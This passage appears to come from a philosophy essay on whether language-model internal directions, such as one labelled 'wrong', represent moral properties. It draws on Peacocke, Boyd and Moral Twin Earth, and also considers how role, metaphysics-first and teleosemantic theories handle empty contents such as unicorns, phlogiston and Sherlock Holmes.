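Moral realists hold that moral claims are attempts to report facts, and that some succeed. Peacocke defends a version of this view in a 2025 chapter, "Moral Realism: A Rationalist Metaphysics-First Treatment". The abstract of his Paris lecture, *Moral realism*, outlines the main ideas. Peacocke argues against no-priority views, which make moral properties depend partly on minds. He also denies that "reflective equilibrium", the process of adjusting our principles and our judgments about cases until they fit together, can supply all the objectivity morality needs. He then offers an account of what moral properties are and a matching account of what it takes to grasp moral concepts.

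If wrongness doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, we need to know how thinkers are related to it, since they can't come into physical contact with it as they can with a table. Peacocke, a rationalist, holds that people can know basic moral principles without relying on experience. A review of *The Realm of Reason* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews places his general form of rationalism between two extremes: positing a special faculty that puts us in contact with truths knowable without experience, and holding that our knowledge of them follows simply from what the concepts involved are.

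On Peacocke's account, thinking of a number as 1 requires tacit knowledge of what it is for there to be one apple. This suggests a demanding standard for networks. For a direction to represent wrongness, the network would presumably need something like tacit knowledge of basic moral principles. The direction would have to respond to whatever makes an act wrong, such as pointless suffering, and not just to signs that people disapprove.

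Researchers could test for this much as von Klinski and colleagues tested for truth. They could write two versions of a story in which a man beats his servant, one in which the neighbours are horrified and one in which they approve. If the direction is active only in the first, "condemned" is a better label than "wrong". For more cases, they would need acts that people accepted although they were wrong, such as keeping slaves in ancient Athens. Choosing these acts requires a moral view but not a metaphysical one, since plenty of people know that slavery is wrong without having an opinion about moral realism.

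Other realists explain our relation to moral properties causally. Richard Boyd treats "good" much like "water". Roughly, a word refers to the property that causally regulates its use, so that over time, what people say using the word tends to become approximately true of that property. In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, Horgan and Timmons (1996) argue against this theory with a variation on Putnam's story.

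Suppose that, after ideal reflection, people on Earth would all accept a consequentialist theory, which judges acts by their results. The property this theory describes regulates how they use moral words. The people of Moral Twin Earth live in much the same way and use the same words, but ideal reflection would lead them to a deontological theory, on which some acts are wrong even if they have the best results. A different property regulates how they use moral words.

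On Boyd's theory, "wrong" then refers to different properties on the two planets, as "water" does on Earth and Twin Earth. If a visitor from Earth says that breaking a promise to save five people isn't wrong, and her host says that it is, they are talking about different things and could both be right. Horgan and Timmons don't find this credible. They think the two peoples would translate each other's moral words in the obvious way and argue with each other about morals. They call theories like Boyd's "chauvinistic" for building one group's moral standards into the meaning of its words.

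The problem may also arise on Earth. Horgan and Timmons describe a dispute between Putnam and his colleague Robert Nozick, who held that all government spending on welfare is morally impermissible. Both had thought hard about the matter, and their basic standards probably differed. If different properties regulated their use of moral words, Boyd's theory implies that they never really disagreed.

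A defender could tie moral words to platitudes that people on both planets accept, such as "if an act is wrong, all things considered, you ought not to do it". The words would then mean the same on both. Horgan and Timmons reply that such platitudes are too thin to single out one property. This resembles the difficulty Putnam's permutations raised for role theories.

Suppose each planet trains a language model on its own books, and each model has a direction labelled "wrong". Unlike the models for water, which were identical inside but may have had different contents, these two models differ inside because their directions respond to different acts. If Horgan and Timmons are right, the directions may still have the same content. A probe trained on one model could then do badly on the other without showing that they represent different things. The directions would share a role in how each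 model describes people criticising, excusing and giving advice, and a role theorist would look at that role.

Moral Twin Earth also gives Peacocke some support, because his case for the explanation claim depends on different domains needing different relations. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* summarises the objection as the claim that causal theories are plausible for names and natural kinds but not for moral words. *Rationalist Metaphysics, Semantics and Metasemantics* (2018) proposes that moral properties are among those that make right actions rational. This makes them suited to be what moral words refer to, and the words on both planets could refer to them. On this proposal, the theory of reference has to mention what moral properties are, as Peacocke thinks it must.

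Naturalness might also settle what moral words refer to. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) discusses Timothy Williamson's suggestion that when two communities have different values, one community's moral words may pick out more natural properties than the other's. The paper accepts this but argues that the real difficulty is deciding how to act, not determining reference. If the visitor from Earth learned that her word "wrong" picked out the more natural property, she would still have to decide whether to break the promise.

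Philosophers who reject moral realism would interpret the label "wrong" differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) distinguishes non-cognitivists from error theorists. Non-cognitivists think that moral claims are not attempts to report facts, and many think they express attitudes such as disapproval. On their view, a direction labelled "wrong" may affect a model's output without representing any property. Error theorists think that moral claims are attempts to report facts but that there are no such facts, and the encyclopedia compares these claims to claims about phlogiston. On this view, the label could be accurate even though nothing has ever been wrong. Probes and interventions would give the same results on either view.

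### Unicorns, phlogiston and Sherlock Holmes

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about things that don't exist, and an autoencoder could easily find a unit that responds to text about unicorns. Unicorns don't exist, so the unit can't get its content from a relation to one.

Role theories can most easily explain content about things that do not exist, because a word can have a role without referring to anything. Chemists once reasoned that a candle under a jar goes out because the air has taken up all the phlogiston it can hold. If a model speaking as a phlogiston chemist has a state that plays the same role as their word "phlogiston", then on these theories the state has the same kind of content as the word, whether or not phlogiston exists.

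Fictional people are a little harder for a theory that fixes content by internal role. If a writer who had never heard of Arthur Conan Doyle happened to write the same detective stories, word for word, it would be natural to say that there were two fictional detectives, both called Sherlock Holmes. A model trained on Doyle's stories could be internally identical to one trained on the other writer's, so internal roles couldn't make the two models represent different detectives. A role theorist who wants to distinguish the detectives has to add a link to the author. So content may depend on a system's surroundings even when those surroundings don't contain the thing it represents.

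A metaphysics-first theorist has to say what the metaphysics of an empty domain could be. For unicorns, she can start with real things, because a unicorn is supposed to be a horselike animal with a horn. Fitting that description may not be enough to make an animal a unicorn. Kripke argued that digging up the bones of one-horned horses wouldn't by itself show that there had been unicorns, since the animals might have had no connection with the legend. Still, nobody could explain the idea of a unicorn without mentioning animals and horns.

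Phlogiston is a harder case for Peacocke than absolute space, even though it passes the test that absolute space fails. We can learn what phlogiston would have been only from what the chemists said about it, so meaning seems to come before metaphysics here. Peacocke could reply that the chemists described phlogiston as a substance that leaves burning things, so an account of their idea has to include what substances and burning are. The relevant domain would then be matter, and that domain isn't empty.

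He could treat Holmes in a similar way. Many philosophers think Holmes is a real but abstract object, something like a plot or a melody, which Doyle created by writing. What makes Holmes the character he is then depends on what Doyle wrote. But when Doyle wrote his first sentence about Holmes, the character did not yet exist for him to think about. Doyle was making up a man from ideas about detectives, London and violins. Readers can think about the character only because Doyle did this, and an account of their thoughts would have to mention what fictional characters are.

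Teleosemantics has the most trouble with empty contents. On Millikan's theory, a state represents the condition that had to hold for its use to help, and the presence of a unicorn has never been such a condition because unicorns don't exist. She could build the content from parts with histories of their own, such as states for horses and horns, much as Othello-GPT combined its states for single squares into impossible boards. That works fairly well for unicorns, but not for a name like "Sherlock Holmes", whose content isn't a combination of other contents.

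Shea's theory gives a worse result for phlogiston. A chemist who judged that the air in a jar was full of phlogiston would correctly predict that a candle wouldn't burn in it. The prediction would succeed because the air had too little oxygen. Shea's theory bases content on the condition that directly explains success, so it seems to imply that the chemist's state represented a lack of oxygen. His judgment would then be true, even though he was plainly wrong about what was in the jar. Shea could answer that the theory is meant for simpler states than a chemist's beliefs, but a language model's state for phlogiston is presumably learned from those beliefs.

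The difficulty is smaller if a model has learned only to predict text and its states represent how things are according to that text, because old chemistry books and stories about unicorns exist whether or not they are true. But the theory would then treat the Golden Gate Bridge and the unicorn alike. To explain why one state is about something real and the other isn't, we would have to trace the texts back to the people who wrote them, some of whom had seen the bridge.
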